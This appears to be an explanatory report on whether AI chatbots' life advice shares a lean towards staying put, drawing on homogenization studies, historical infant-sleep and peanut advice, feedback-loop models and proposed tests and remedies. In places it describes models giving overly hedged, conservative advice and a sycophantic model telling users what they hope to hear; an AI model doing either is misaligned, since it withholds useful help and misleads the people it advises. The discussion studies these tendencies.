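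Tests of similar wording are a poor way to find a lean, because two pieces of advice can have the same effect without sharing any wording. A chatbot might tell a nurse to stay in her job until her pension improves and a programmer to stay in his until his shares are worth more. Both answers favour staying, but a program that measures similar text would score them as quite different. It would also find a lot of similarity between two answers that used the same stock phrases to advise one person to stay and another to leave.

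There is better evidence that AI makes people's ideas more alike, which researchers call homogenization. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers who received story ideas from AI produced stories that evaluators rated as more creative, but the stories were also more alike. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) gives a more extreme example from research on designing a toy. Only 6% of the ideas people produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of the ideas produced without it.

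How much variety is lost depends on how people use AI. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found that people who relied heavily on AI drafts wrote less varied stories. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), AI made some aspects of student essays more alike but not others, and a different prompt to the same model made the essays more varied. Asking a model for originality can reduce variety. In a test described in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a model revised 100 product ideas to make each one bolder, and the ideas became much more alike, partly because the model kept adding scents. Some other methods increased variety, but people working without AI still produced the widest range of ideas.

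There is much less evidence about decisions. *AI and jobs* also describes research by Riedl and Bogert on 52,000 chess players who used AI tools to analyse their games. The feedback improved their play, but players across the platform converged on similar openings. The players were making real choices, although a chess program can judge an opening far more reliably than any adviser can judge a marriage.

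None of this research covers decisions about jobs, partners or homes. In the career dilemmas described earlier, three models' answers all favored growth over security, but nobody has checked whether people who use such models end up with more similar careers.

### Could personalised advice increase variety?

Chatbots could also make people's choices more varied. A leaflet gives every reader the same advice, and friends may know only a few ways of living. If someone tells a chatbot about their skills, savings and tastes, it could suggest options that would suit few other people.

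Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, tested this with everyday tastes. In their second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from lists of 150. AI agents then chose for the same people. One agent knew nothing about the person, and another had a summary based on the person's ChatGPT history. The researchers measured how mainstream the choices were and how varied each person's choices were.

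The agent without personal information chose items that were much more popular than those people chose for themselves, by 2.2 standard deviations. The personalised agent chose items that were less popular than people's own choices, by about 0.7 standard deviations, so it made people more distinct from each other, but the range of psychological interests in each person's choices was slightly narrower. In the first study, which used pages that 1,000 people had followed on Facebook, both agents favoured popular pages, the personalised one less strongly.

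These agents made the choices themselves, which is very different from advising people. When people chose from lists that ChatGPT had sorted for them, their choices were almost as distinctive and varied as when the order was random. A suggestion that people can easily ignore may therefore have little effect on variety.

Another test found no clear benefit from personalisation on its most direct measure of variety. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025), people created campaigns with either a generic or a personalised AI system, and the researchers scored how far each campaign differed from the average one. Campaigns made with the generic system scored 53.7 and those made with the personalised system 52.3, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers report indirect evidence that personalisation counters sameness, but people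 seem to have added most of the variety, since AI working alone scored 31.8.

Personalised advice could also preserve variety while discouraging change. For example, a chatbot may suggest that a nurse in Leeds and a fisherman in Cornwall each stay close to what they already do. The two would remain different, but neither would find out what else might have suited them.

### Why sameness slows learning

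Variety gives people more choice and also helps them learn. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of hiring, firms with separate advisers can catch each other's mistakes. In a whole population, people who choose differently from the majority provide evidence about the option most others didn't take.

Suppose that researchers want to compare the happiness of people who left a job with that of people who stayed. The uncertainty in the comparison, its standard error, is:

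standard error = *s* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

Here *s* is the usual spread in happiness among individuals, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people who left and stayed. With a spread of 2 points and 10,000 people split evenly, the standard error is 0.04 points. If only 100 of the 10,000 leave, it rises to about 0.20. The researchers would need about 25 times as many people to recover the lost precision.

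In a country with millions of workers, researchers could probably find enough people who left their jobs. The harder problem is that people who ignore common advice tend to differ from those who follow it, which can hide the harm done by bad advice, as happened with advice about how babies should sleep.

### Infant sleeping position

*Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 83 books and pamphlets on baby care available in the UK between 1940 and 2002. The first to recommend sleeping on the front appeared in 1943. From 1954 to 1988, a substantial share of the texts recommended it, though many others favoured the side or back. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended the back in the 1955 edition of his bestselling *Baby and Child Care* and the front in the 1956 edition. He later argued that a baby lying on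 its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might develop a flattened head.

Nobody had tested the reasoning, though it sounded sensible. An earlier warning against front sleeping had not lasted. In 1944 a New York pathologist, Harold Abramson, noted that two-thirds of infants who had apparently suffocated were lying face down, and a campaign against the position followed. The next year a paediatrician rejected the suffocation theory after covering babies' faces with blankets and measuring the oxygen in the air they breathed. He also objected that the theory made parents feel guilty.

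By 1970 there was statistical evidence that front sleeping was harmful. Two studies had compared babies who died of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), which is sudden and unexplained death, with living babies from the same areas. When Gilbert and colleagues combined the results, they found an odds ratio of 2.93 for front sleeping compared with back sleeping, with a wide plausible range of 1.15 to 7.47. Because SIDS is rare, an odds ratio of 2.93 means that babies who slept on their fronts were about three times as likely to die of it.

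Nobody combined the two studies at the time, and no new study of sleeping position appeared between 1970 and 1986. Several researchers collected data during those years but didn't publish them until later. The researcher who ran the 1970 study doubted his result because it depended on whether he used the baby's usual position or the position at death. Another researcher found that 85% of SIDS victims in a large American study had been lying on their fronts, but dismissed this as normal for the community without giving any figures for living babies. A few books had warned against front sleeping, including in 1953 and 1966, but others went on recommending it until 1988. Books didn't consistently recommend back sleeping until 1995.

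SIDS deaths fell by 50% to 70% in many countries after public campaigns persuaded parents to stop putting babies to sleep on their fronts. Gilbert and colleagues estimated that the old advice had caused about 11,000 deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, assuming that without it the death rate would have been 0.6 per 1,000 births, as it was in the year after the campaign there. They estimated at least 50,000 more deaths in the United States, Australasia and the rest of Europe.

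The researchers call the British estimate crude because it attributes the whole difference in death rates to the advice. It is also uncertain how many of the deaths earlier action would have prevented. Doctors in 1970 might reasonably have wanted more evidence than two studies before reversing their advice. But a careful review would at least have given them a strong reason to collect more, and instead they published nothing on the subject for 16 years.

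### How the advice hid its own harm

Front sleeping looked less dangerous while books and doctors recommended it. The combined odds ratio for front compared with back sleeping was 2.95 in studies from before the advice changed and 6.91 in later studies. Gilbert and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to which families followed the advice. Families whose babies were already at low risk, often because the family was better off, were more likely to do what doctors recommended. While doctors recommended front sleeping, these low-risk babies made it look safer than it was. After the advice changed, these families put their babies to sleep on their backs, which left a larger share of high-risk babies among those still sleeping on their fronts.

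An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there are 100,000 low-risk babies and 100,000 high-risk babies. If they all slept on their backs, 50 of the low-risk babies and 150 of the high-risk babies would die. Sleeping on the front makes every baby four times as likely to die.

| | Low-risk babies on front | High-risk babies on front | Deaths per 100,000 on front | Deaths per 100,000 on back | Apparent increase in risk |
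|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice favours the front | 80% | 40% | 333 | 125 | 2.7 times |
| Advice opposes the front | 10% | 30% | 500 | 94 | 5.3 times |

The true increase in risk is fourfold in both rows. If sleeping on the front raised the risk by only 50%, the comparison in the first row would show no difference. Researchers eventually noticed the danger of front sleeping because it was so large, and they could easily have missed a smaller one.

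Other things may have contributed to the change. Grieving parents may have been less willing to say they had used a position doctors warned against, and researchers may have been slower to publish results that contradicted the advice of the time.

Researchers could similarly misjudge advice to stay in a job if people with savings and good managers are the most willing to follow it, since they would probably be happier anyway.

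### Peanut avoidance

Advice about peanuts was wrong in the opposite way, because it told parents to avoid something. In 1998 the UK Department of Health advised that babies with a family history of allergy should not eat peanuts until they were three, according to *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy*. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended the same for high-risk babies. *The Long Arc of Recommendations to Prevent Peanut and Egg Allergies* (Lin, 2026) describes this as a consensus of experts. According to Straight Arrow News' *Peanut allergies have long plagued kids*, the experts acknowledged at the time that they had little scientific evidence, but the advice seemed "reasonable" to them.

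Between 1997 and 2008, the share of American children with a reported peanut allergy rose from 0.4% to 1.4%. The advice can't have caused all of this increase, because concern about rising allergy rates was one reason for giving it. The increase could even have seemed to confirm that parents needed to be more careful.

Israel provided the missing comparison because many parents there gave their babies a peanut snack called Bamba. Jewish children in the UK were about ten times as likely as Israeli children to have a peanut allergy, according to *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention*. The two groups had similar ancestry but differed in more than diet, so the comparison couldn't show that avoiding peanuts caused allergies, but it gave researchers a reason to run a trial.

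That trial, known as LEAP, enrolled 640 babies with severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. *Randomized trial of peanut consumption in infants at risk for peanut allergy* (2015) reports that each child was randomly assigned to eat or avoid peanut products until age five. By then, 17.2% of the avoidance group had a peanut allergy, compared with 3.2% of the group that ate peanut, according to *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy*. Eating peanut products early therefore prevented about one allergy for every seven high-risk children.

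In 2008 the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew its advice to avoid peanuts, and the UK did the same in 2009. American guidelines began recommending early peanuts for high-risk babies in 2015 and added detail in 2017. In 2021 new guidelines extended the recommendation to all babies who had not already had a reaction, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia.

Diagnoses of peanut allergy then fell. Gabryszewski, Dudley and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy*, used medical records to follow American children up to age three. Among those whose records began between September 2012 and August 2014, 0.79% were diagnosed with peanut allergy, compared with 0.45% of those whose records began between February 2017 and January 2019, a fall of 43%.

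The researchers compared children before and after the guidelines, with no similar group that went without them, so other changes over the same years, such as in how doctors diagnosed allergies, could have contributed. They relied on diagnosis codes rather than allergy tests and didn't know what the children had eaten. The clinics also may not have been typical of the country (HCPLive, 2025).

Corinne Keet, an allergy researcher who wasn't involved, was surprised by the fall because she had expected greater awareness of allergies to lead to more diagnoses, according to Michigan Public's *Reversing peanut advice prevented tens of thousands of allergy cases, researchers say*. Her own research had also found that many families weren't fully following the new guidelines. If early peanuts cut each child's risk by 81%, as in the trial, a 43% fall would require about 53% of children to switch from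 avoiding peanuts to eating them regularly (0.43 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 0.53). That is possible, but families would have had to change their habits a lot within a few years. The trial is strong evidence that early peanuts prevent allergies in high-risk babies, but the medical records are weaker evidence of how much the new advice helped the whole population.

In both the sleeping advice and the peanut advice, experts had a plausible theory and little evidence. A general bias towards inaction can't explain both mistakes, because the sleeping advice recommended an active practice while the peanut advice recommended avoidance. The peanut mistake was easier to correct because parents in another country were doing the opposite and researchers could run a trial. For sleeping position, Gilbert and colleagues found no randomised trials.

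A company can correct its chatbot's advice much faster than dozens of authors can revise their books. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and a single release can spread a new mistake just as quickly.

### When models learn from advice that models gave

Later models may also learn from the effects of earlier ones. If chatbots persuade people to stay in their jobs, and those people write online about why staying was sensible, the next generation of models will learn from what they wrote. Researchers have proposed several ways this feedback could reduce variety or preserve mistakes.

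Model collapse is the decline in a model's performance when developers train it on text that other models produced. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) distinguishes this from knowledge collapse, an ongoing narrowing of the ideas that circulate in a society. Model collapse can happen without affecting what people believe, for example if developers notice the problem and discard the model.

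### How accurate advice could reduce knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, present a mathematical model in which even accurate advice can cause knowledge to collapse. It works in four steps:

1. Good decisions require general knowledge, such as how pensions work, and knowledge of the person's own situation, such as when she wants to retire. Each makes the other more useful.
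2. When people study their own situation, they also add a little to the general knowledge that everybody shares. They don't take this benefit to others into account when deciding how much effort to make.
3. AI gives people good advice about their own situation, so they make less effort and add less to general knowledge.
4. As general knowledge shrinks, further effort becomes less worthwhile, and people do even less.

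In the economists' model, general knowledge eventually falls to zero if AI advice is accurate enough and people's effort to learn falls sharply enough in response. People can therefore be better off with moderately accurate personal advice than with very accurate advice. Better ways of sharing what people learn always help in the model. The economists also consider making AI's personal advice less precise so that people keep learning for themselves.

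Some evidence supports the third step. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite research showing that people became less active on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, after they began asking AI instead. Other research found a similar pattern on Wikipedia for topics that ChatGPT covers well. But a fall in contributions to two websites is far from a collapse in knowledge, and some of the lost questions may already have had good answers.

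*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) raises five objections. The most important is that nobody has measured how much people reduce their effort in response to AI, although the main result depends on it. The others are that the division between general and personal knowledge may not be fixed, that AI may be able to produce general knowledge, that similar alarms about new technology have a long history, and that governments might not be able to make AI advice less accurate on purpose.

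Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar partly answer the objection that AI can produce knowledge. In one extension of their model, AI generates some new data without human effort, and general knowledge stops falling before it reaches zero. How much AI can contribute probably depends on the subject. AI has helped scientists design new proteins, but it can't find out how people fare after leaving a certain kind of job unless some people leave.

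### How feedback can distort what people believe

A second mathematical model concerns how AI combines what people already believe. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), everyone receives one piece of evidence about an unknown quantity. They then adjust their beliefs towards those of their contacts and towards an AI system's answer, while the AI system learns from what people currently believe:

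person's next belief = (1 − *β*) × average belief of their contacts + *β* × AI's answer

AI's next answer = *ρ* × its last answer + (1 − *ρ*) × average belief in its training data

Here *β* is how much a person relies on AI, and *ρ* is how slowly the AI system changes. Both averages can give some people more weight than others. Everyone eventually reaches the same belief, which the researchers compare with the simple average of all the original evidence.

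When the AI system updates quickly, it learns from beliefs that it has just influenced. If a large group already has too much influence, the system can increase it. The researchers prove that with fast enough updating, no range of training weights reliably improves on having no AI across the social networks they consider. With slower updating, such a range exists. Learning improves even with fast updating when separate systems each learn about a particular topic from the people who know most about it.

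Frequent updates could therefore help a company correct a known mistake but make it harder to notice an unknown one. But the model leaves out an important source of correction, because people in the model receive no new evidence after the start. In practice, someone who follows bad advice may find out that it was bad.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) show in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that feedback can overwhelm new evidence even as it continues to arrive. They use "lock-in" to mean that one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. In their model, a chatbot combines all its users' beliefs and reports the result back to them. Each user treats the chatbot's view as independent evidence, even though it already includes the user's own, and so counts the same evidence twice.

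Whether this leads to a false belief depends on three numbers. *U* is the number of users, *λ*₁ is how much weight the chatbot gives each user's belief, and *λ*₂ is how much weight each user gives the chatbot's. If one user reports a belief based on one unit of evidence, the chatbot counts it as *λ*₁ units, and each user then counts it as *λ*₁*λ*₂. Across all users, the original unit has become:

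*U* × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂

If this value is greater than 1, confidence grows faster from repetition than from new evidence, and the group becomes certain of a false answer. With 100 users, weights of 0.05 give a value of 0.25 and people reach the truth, but weights of 0.2 give a value of 4 and they don't. The direction of the error depends on chance in the early evidence, so a mistake can last even if the chatbot doesn't lean either way.

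With millions of users, even tiny weights would exceed the limit, so the assumption that weights stay constant is important. Qiu and colleagues note that people may give each opinion less weight as the group gets larger, and that fact-checking can interrupt the loop. Users who realised the chatbot was repeating their own views could also discount what it told them.

### Evidence for lock-in

Qiu and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with 100 artificial users, all played by GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The users held opinions on questions such as whether a falling population is good for future generations, and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had access to all their opinions. On all four topics, the group ended up close to one extreme. But the artificial users received no new facts between rounds, and they may not respond to an authority the way people do.

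The researchers also analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in what users wrote. Variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users, as expected under lock-in, but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend in variety turned downward each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model.

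The researchers followed the most active 1% of users to check whether individuals had changed, controlling for differences between them. New versions appeared to reduce variety on all six measures, but only two of the effects were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might attract different questions or handle some tasks better. The analysis also measured what people wrote about, not what they believed or decided.

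People who check advice for themselves may be able to prevent this kind of stagnation. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues based on Rogers' paradox, from research on social learning. Copying others takes less effort than finding things out, so more people copy. But as fewer people gather new information, the copied information goes out of date, and the population ends up no better off than if nobody had copied. Collins and colleagues found that adding an AI system that learns from everyone's average behaviour didn't remove the paradox. The population did benefit when people who had copied something that failed then learned for themselves.

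That solution requires people to notice when advice has failed. A chess player who copies a bad opening may find out within minutes, but someone who stays in the wrong job may never know what another job would have been like.

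## Finding and reducing a shared lean

Researchers can detect a lean towards the status quo by giving a chatbot the same choice twice with the starting point reversed. Suppose a nurse at a hospital asks about a job at a clinic, and a nurse in that clinic job asks about the hospital job. If switching takes no money or effort and the two nurses want the same things, one should switch and the other should stay. A chatbot that tells both to stay is favouring whatever each already has.

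### A mirrored test

The test has four steps:

1. Write a dilemma with two options, either of which the person could already have, and make clear that switching costs nothing.
2. Write two versions with identical facts, changing only which option is the current one.
3. Ask about each version in two ways, "Should I move?" and "Should I stay?", because some models tend to answer "no" whatever the question.
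4. Put each of the four questions to the model many times, in a new chat each time, and record what it recommends.

These invented results show 100 answers to each question:

| Current job | Question | "Yes" | "No" | Advised to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Should I move to the clinic? | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| Hospital | Should I stay at the hospital? | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Clinic | Should I move to the hospital? | 40 | 60 | 60% |
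| Clinic | Should I stay at the clinic? | 40 | 60 | 40% |

Overall, 60% of the answers recommend staying, 10 points more than half. The model also recommends the hospital 60% of the time and answers "no" 60% of the time, so it has three leans of 10 points each. In the first row, all three favour staying, which gives 50 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 80%. In the last row, only the lean towards the status quo does, which gives 50 + 10 − 10 − 10 = 40%. A researcher who asked only the first question would have estimated the lean towards the status quo at 30 points instead of 10.

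The researcher doesn't need to know which job is better, because staying is right for the nurse who already has the better job and wrong for the other nurse. Staying is therefore the right answer in exactly half of the cases, so the lean as defined at the start, (S − L)/N, equals the share of people told to stay minus 50%.

One dilemma proves little, so the researcher repeats the test on perhaps 200 and counts how often the advice flips. Suppose the model recommends the same option from both starting points in 140 dilemmas, recommends staying both times in 42, and recommends leaving both times in 18. The 60 flips show how easily the starting point changes the advice, and the gap between 42 and 18 shows which way the model leans. It recommends staying in 224 of 400 cases, or 56%, which is 6 percentage points above an even split. If the model had no lean, chance would produce a gap this large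 only about three times in 1,000.

Several research groups have used parts of this design. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) counts a model as biased when it prefers whichever option is marked as the status quo, even after the researchers swap the labels. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), since updated with later models, had each model play 24 people choosing among four ways to divide a road safety budget, with each option presented in turn as the current one. All the models showed considerable status quo bias, though GPT-4o showed less than the others. But the models were choosing in the role of other people, and they may behave differently when they give advice.

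Wording can also shift advice by emphasising gains or losses. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) uses three versions of each question. For example, one version gives a 60% chance that an investment will pay off, another gives a 40% chance that it won't, and the third states the same odds neutrally. Another question is about quitting a part-time job to study for an exam. The models can answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". A mirrored test should count "uncertain" separately, since a person who gets that answer will often leave things as they are for now.

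### What the test misses

In reality, changing jobs costs something, so staying can be right whichever job the nurse starts in. A researcher can allow for this by raising the new job's pay until the model recommends moving. If moving costs the nurse £1,500 but the model recommends it only when she would gain £4,000, its threshold is £2,500 too high. That estimate is accurate only if the £1,500 accounts for everything she would lose by moving, including colleagues she likes.

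Some decisions can't be mirrored. Whether to have a first child is one, because parents can't ask whether to go back to having none. Ending a marriage isn't the opposite of starting one either, because the years together change what both people stand to lose. A mirrored test also can't detect a lean that doesn't depend on the starting point, such as a tendency to recommend AI careers to everybody.

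The test also uses single questions, but a lean can shrink in a longer conversation, as ChatGPT-5.5's lean towards giving did in the donation experiment. Researchers would get a more realistic result if they had people with real dilemmas talk to the model and then changed only the starting point in copies of those conversations.

Even a perfect test wouldn't show whether the lean does harm.

### Randomising advice to learn from it

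A company could ask willing users how they are doing six months after they asked for advice. That would reveal obvious disasters. But comparing people who followed the advice with people who ignored it would repeat the mistake that made front sleeping look safer than it was, because the two groups differ in other ways.

Randomising the advice would solve this problem. Researchers could limit the trial to cases that the model rates as close to even, to avoid giving people advice that it predicts would be bad for them. Half of these people would get an answer that favours staying and half an answer that favours leaving. If the model has no lean, the two groups should do about equally well. If the group nudged towards leaving does better, leaving was the better choice more often than the model predicted, and its advice has been too cautious.

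Such a trial would have to be large. If the nudge changes the decisions of 5% of people and each gains 2 points of happiness on a ten-point scale, the average difference between the groups is only 0.1 points. With a typical standard deviation of 2 points, researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

People would need to know that chance had influenced their advice, which might make them less likely to follow it. A gentler design would give everyone the same arguments but vary which side comes first, though the effect would probably be smaller. Or a company that has already decided to correct a lean in its chatbot could give the new version to a random half of its users a few months early and compare the two halves' outcomes. To measure crowding as well, it would have to give the new version to a larger share of people in some towns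 than in others.

### Asking the model whether it could be wrong

The easiest remedy is to ask a follow-up question. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o questions and followed each answer with "could you be wrong?" One question was about the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people choose less often or less happily when they have more options. ChatGPT first explained the effect and the evidence for it. It mentioned that the effect is disputed only after the follow-up, although an analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect of almost zero.

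Hills ran each case more than ten times with similar results, and reports comparable results with three other models from 2025. But these are demonstrations, and he didn't measure how often the follow-up led to a better recommendation. On a moral dilemma, ChatGPT answered the first follow-up with better-known biases and named omission bias only after he repeated the question. A user who doesn't already suspect a lean towards inaction would probably stop before then.

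A challenge can also push the answer in a particular direction. When Cahyono and Subramanian told models "But I think you are wrong", the answers often became more neutral. For someone deciding whether to leave, a neutral answer may have the same result as "stay". If "could you be wrong?" has a similar effect, it will correct overconfident advice to leave better than it corrects overcautious advice to stay.

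Models also tend to keep their own answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model was more likely to keep its first answer when it could see that answer. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model the answer came from a different model: it changed the answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This suggests that people could check advice by pasting it into a new chat, saying it came from someone else, and asking what is wrong with it, though the experiment didn't test personal advice.

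### Laying out the options without a recommendation

A chatbot could describe what staying and leaving would each involve and let the user choose. This allows for differences in what people want and avoids a recommendation based on one side of the story. But it requires more work from people who may have come because they were tired of going over the arguments.

Omitting the recommendation doesn't necessarily remove the lean, because the model still chooses what to include. In van Nuenen's comparison, Reddit's top comments used about five phrases that encouraged action for every one that only affirmed or comforted the person. The models used about one phrase that encouraged action for every four that affirmed or comforted. The models also urged people to consider their partner's point of view far more often than the commenters did, and one model did so 32 times as often. A reply like that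 may contain no recommendation, yet it assumes that the relationship will continue.

A list of options can be more balanced if it gives a first step for each one. Someone deciding whether to leave her partner needs no instructions to stay, but to leave she may need to know how to find a flat or a lawyer. Without those details, she can stay immediately but has to work out how to leave by herself.

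### Asking about aims first

Asking what someone wants before answering can prevent advice that suits the average user but not her. Models differ widely in how much they ask. Among the older models that Cahyono and Subramanian tested on life decisions, DeepSeek's chat model asked six or more questions in 61% of replies, while GPT-4o asked none in 42%. The models tended to ask more when the case for acting was less clear, which is sensible because the person's own aims matter most then.

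Answering questions takes effort, and if a quarter of users give up before the sixth one, they get no advice and will mostly carry on as they were. The questions can also lean. "How much do you have in savings?" brings to mind the risk of leaving, while "How would you feel if nothing had changed in five years?" brings to mind the risk of staying. And if a user's answers reveal what she hopes to hear, a sycophantic model can then agree with her.

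To avoid this, the model could ask about both jobs without asking which one she has, compare them blind, and only then consider the downsides of switching. This would be a mirrored test on her own question. But people tend to reveal their current job in the first sentence, so the model would have to remove that detail before comparing the jobs.

### Tailoring the advice

Giving everyone the same advice does the most damage where people differ most. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a firm that employs both young single parents who are short of cash and older workers who urgently need to save. No single savings rate suits both groups. The firm could set each employee's default according to age and income, but the paper points out that the firm can't see everything that matters, such as a spouse's savings or an expected inheritance.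 Employers also worried about the legal risk of treating employees unequally.

Unlike a pension form, a chatbot can ask about the inheritance. Tailoring advice can also reduce crowding. But it requires people to share private information, and a model with little information may fill the gaps with assumptions about people of that age, sex or class. If it assumes that women value security, for example, it could lean one way for women and the other way for men, and a test that averaged the two would show no lean.

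### Using several advisers

Asking several models helps if they lean in different directions. Suppose that in close cases one model recommends staying 60% of the time, another 50% and a third 40%, and that their answers are otherwise independent. The majority then recommends staying exactly half the time.

If they all lean the same way, a majority vote makes the lean worse. With three models that each recommend staying 60% of the time, the share of cases in which at least two of them do so is:

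3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648

The lean has grown from 10 points to almost 15, and the user may be more confident because the advisers agree.

Models from different companies can share a lean even when they disagree about many other things. When four models sorted van Nuenen's relationship posts into 70 kinds of problem, all four agreed on only 17.8% of them. Yet all four leaned less towards leaving than Reddit did, though to different degrees, so the choice of model still matters. A friend, a careers adviser or someone who has made the same move is more likely than a second chatbot to lean differently from the first. But people who collect opinions can keep asking until someone tells them what they want to hear.

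### Retraining the model

Only the developer can correct the advice for everyone, including people who would never think to ask a follow-up question. But it is hard to change the lean by the right amount and only where it exists.

Instructions can have uneven effects. When van Nuenen asked models to write as Reddit commenters would, the gap in hedging narrowed by 48%, but the gap in language that gives people permission to act widened by 77%. DeepSeek became much blunter, while GPT-4.1-nano mostly kept hedging.

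Developers can also adjust a model's internal activity directly. Cahyono and Subramanian recorded this activity, a long list of numbers, while a small Qwen model read 50 questions about serious decisions and 50 about trivial ones. They subtracted one average from the other and added the difference back while the model was answering:

new activity = old activity + *α* × (average for serious questions − average for trivial questions)

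A positive *α* made the model more hesitant and a negative *α* made it more direct, with values further from zero having larger effects. But the control was crude. When asked whether to take a walk or stretch, the adjusted model gave irrelevant advice about thinking carefully before buying a laptop.

Training can also overcorrect. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven recent models for six common human biases. In every model, four of the six ran in the opposite direction to the human bias. The paper hypothesizes that heavy training on which answers people prefer may have taught the models to give answers that sound rational. Each bias was tested with only five questions, and the reversal was firmly established at the level of individual questions for just one bias, the effect of describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss.

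### Recommending or requiring a decision

Economists have studied a similar choice between setting a default and making people decide for themselves. Until November 1997, a large American financial company gave new employees 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the retirement savings plan. The company then moved to a telephone system, and new employees had to call if they wanted to join. Carroll and colleagues compared people hired in the first seven months of 1997 with people hired in the same months of 1998.

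Requiring a decision raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points. Three months after being hired, employees who had to decide were saving at rates the later group took 30 months to reach. The company switched from paper to telephone enrolment at the same time, so the economists couldn't fully separate the two changes. Other changes that month made the plan more attractive to the later group, so they think the true effect was, if anything, larger.

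The model includes two reasons people stick with a default. They may wait for a more convenient time to act, which is reasonable, or they may keep putting off a task because they give too much weight to the effort it takes today. A required decision works best when people are prone to procrastinate and differ widely in what suits them. A default works best when one option suits most people, or when people understand the subject less well than whoever sets the default.

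A simplified calculation shows how this applies to advice. Let *q* be the share of people for whom a recommendation would be wrong, *w* the share who would choose wrongly by themselves, *M* the cost of a wrong choice and *k* the cost of working it out alone. If everyone follows the recommendation, giving one is better when:

*q* × *M* < *w* × *M* + *k*, or *q* < *w* + *k*/*M*

Suppose a mistake costs £2,000, deciding takes £100 worth of effort, and a quarter of people would choose wrongly alone. A recommendation is then worthwhile if it is wrong for fewer than 30% of people. "Choose the fund with low fees" probably passes that test, but "stay in your job" probably doesn't. Telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance passes easily, because the harm from a mistake is so large that even a small reduction in mistakes is worth far more than the effort saved.

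A chatbot can't copy the company's method exactly. The savings form came in a packet with other forms that employees were legally required to return, and the personnel department sent reminders, so only about 5% failed to return it. Those employees stayed out of the plan by default, which the company hadn't advertised. A chatbot can encourage someone to set a date for deciding whether to leave her job, but if she closes the window, she stays by default.

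### When the correction is also a lean

A correction applied to all users creates a new shared lean if it is the wrong size or affects the wrong questions. Suppose a model leans 8 points towards staying in relationships and 5 points towards leaving jobs. An instruction to be bolder that moved all advice 8 points towards change would fix the relationship advice but increase the lean in career advice to 13 points. It would also reach everyone at once, leaving few people without the correction for comparison.

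Refusing to recommend anything still tilts people toward whatever happens if they do nothing. By default, an employee considering whether to quit keeps her job, while someone considering a job offer loses it when it expires.

People disagree about whether an adviser can be neutral. One argument against it is that every answer needs an order, a length and a selection of facts, all of which can affect the choice. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about savings plans, where an employer has to use some method of enrolment and the method has large effects. Another argument is that neutrality depends on the benchmark, and an adviser can't match two benchmarks that conflict. Van Nuenen, for example, compares Reddit's readiness to end relationships with the models' preference for talking things over, and treats neither as neutral.

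The argument in favour is that an adviser can be neutral in a narrower, testable sense. A model that gives the same recommendation whichever job the nurse already has, and however she words the question, has no lean towards the status quo or towards "no". It may still overvalue pay or undervalue friendship, but so might any human adviser, and users can correct for values the model states openly. This argument is more useful to developers because they can't remove every influence on a decision, but they can measure particular leans in each subject and reduce them one at a time.

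### What developers say about influence at scale

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants Claude to behave and is used in its training. It notes that Claude talks with a great many people at once, so nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to help people reason for themselves and to avoid making their views more alike. But it also considers deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy a form of dishonesty, and says it may use more specific guidelines to correct overly conservative medical, legal and psychological advice. These aims can conflict. If a woman asks "Should I leave him?", a firm answer has more influence on her decision, but a vague one may not help her make it.

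OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five core values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An earlier version, described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, already asked models not to steer users with an agenda of their own. A model could follow that rule and still lean, because a lean that nobody intended isn't an agenda in the ordinary sense.

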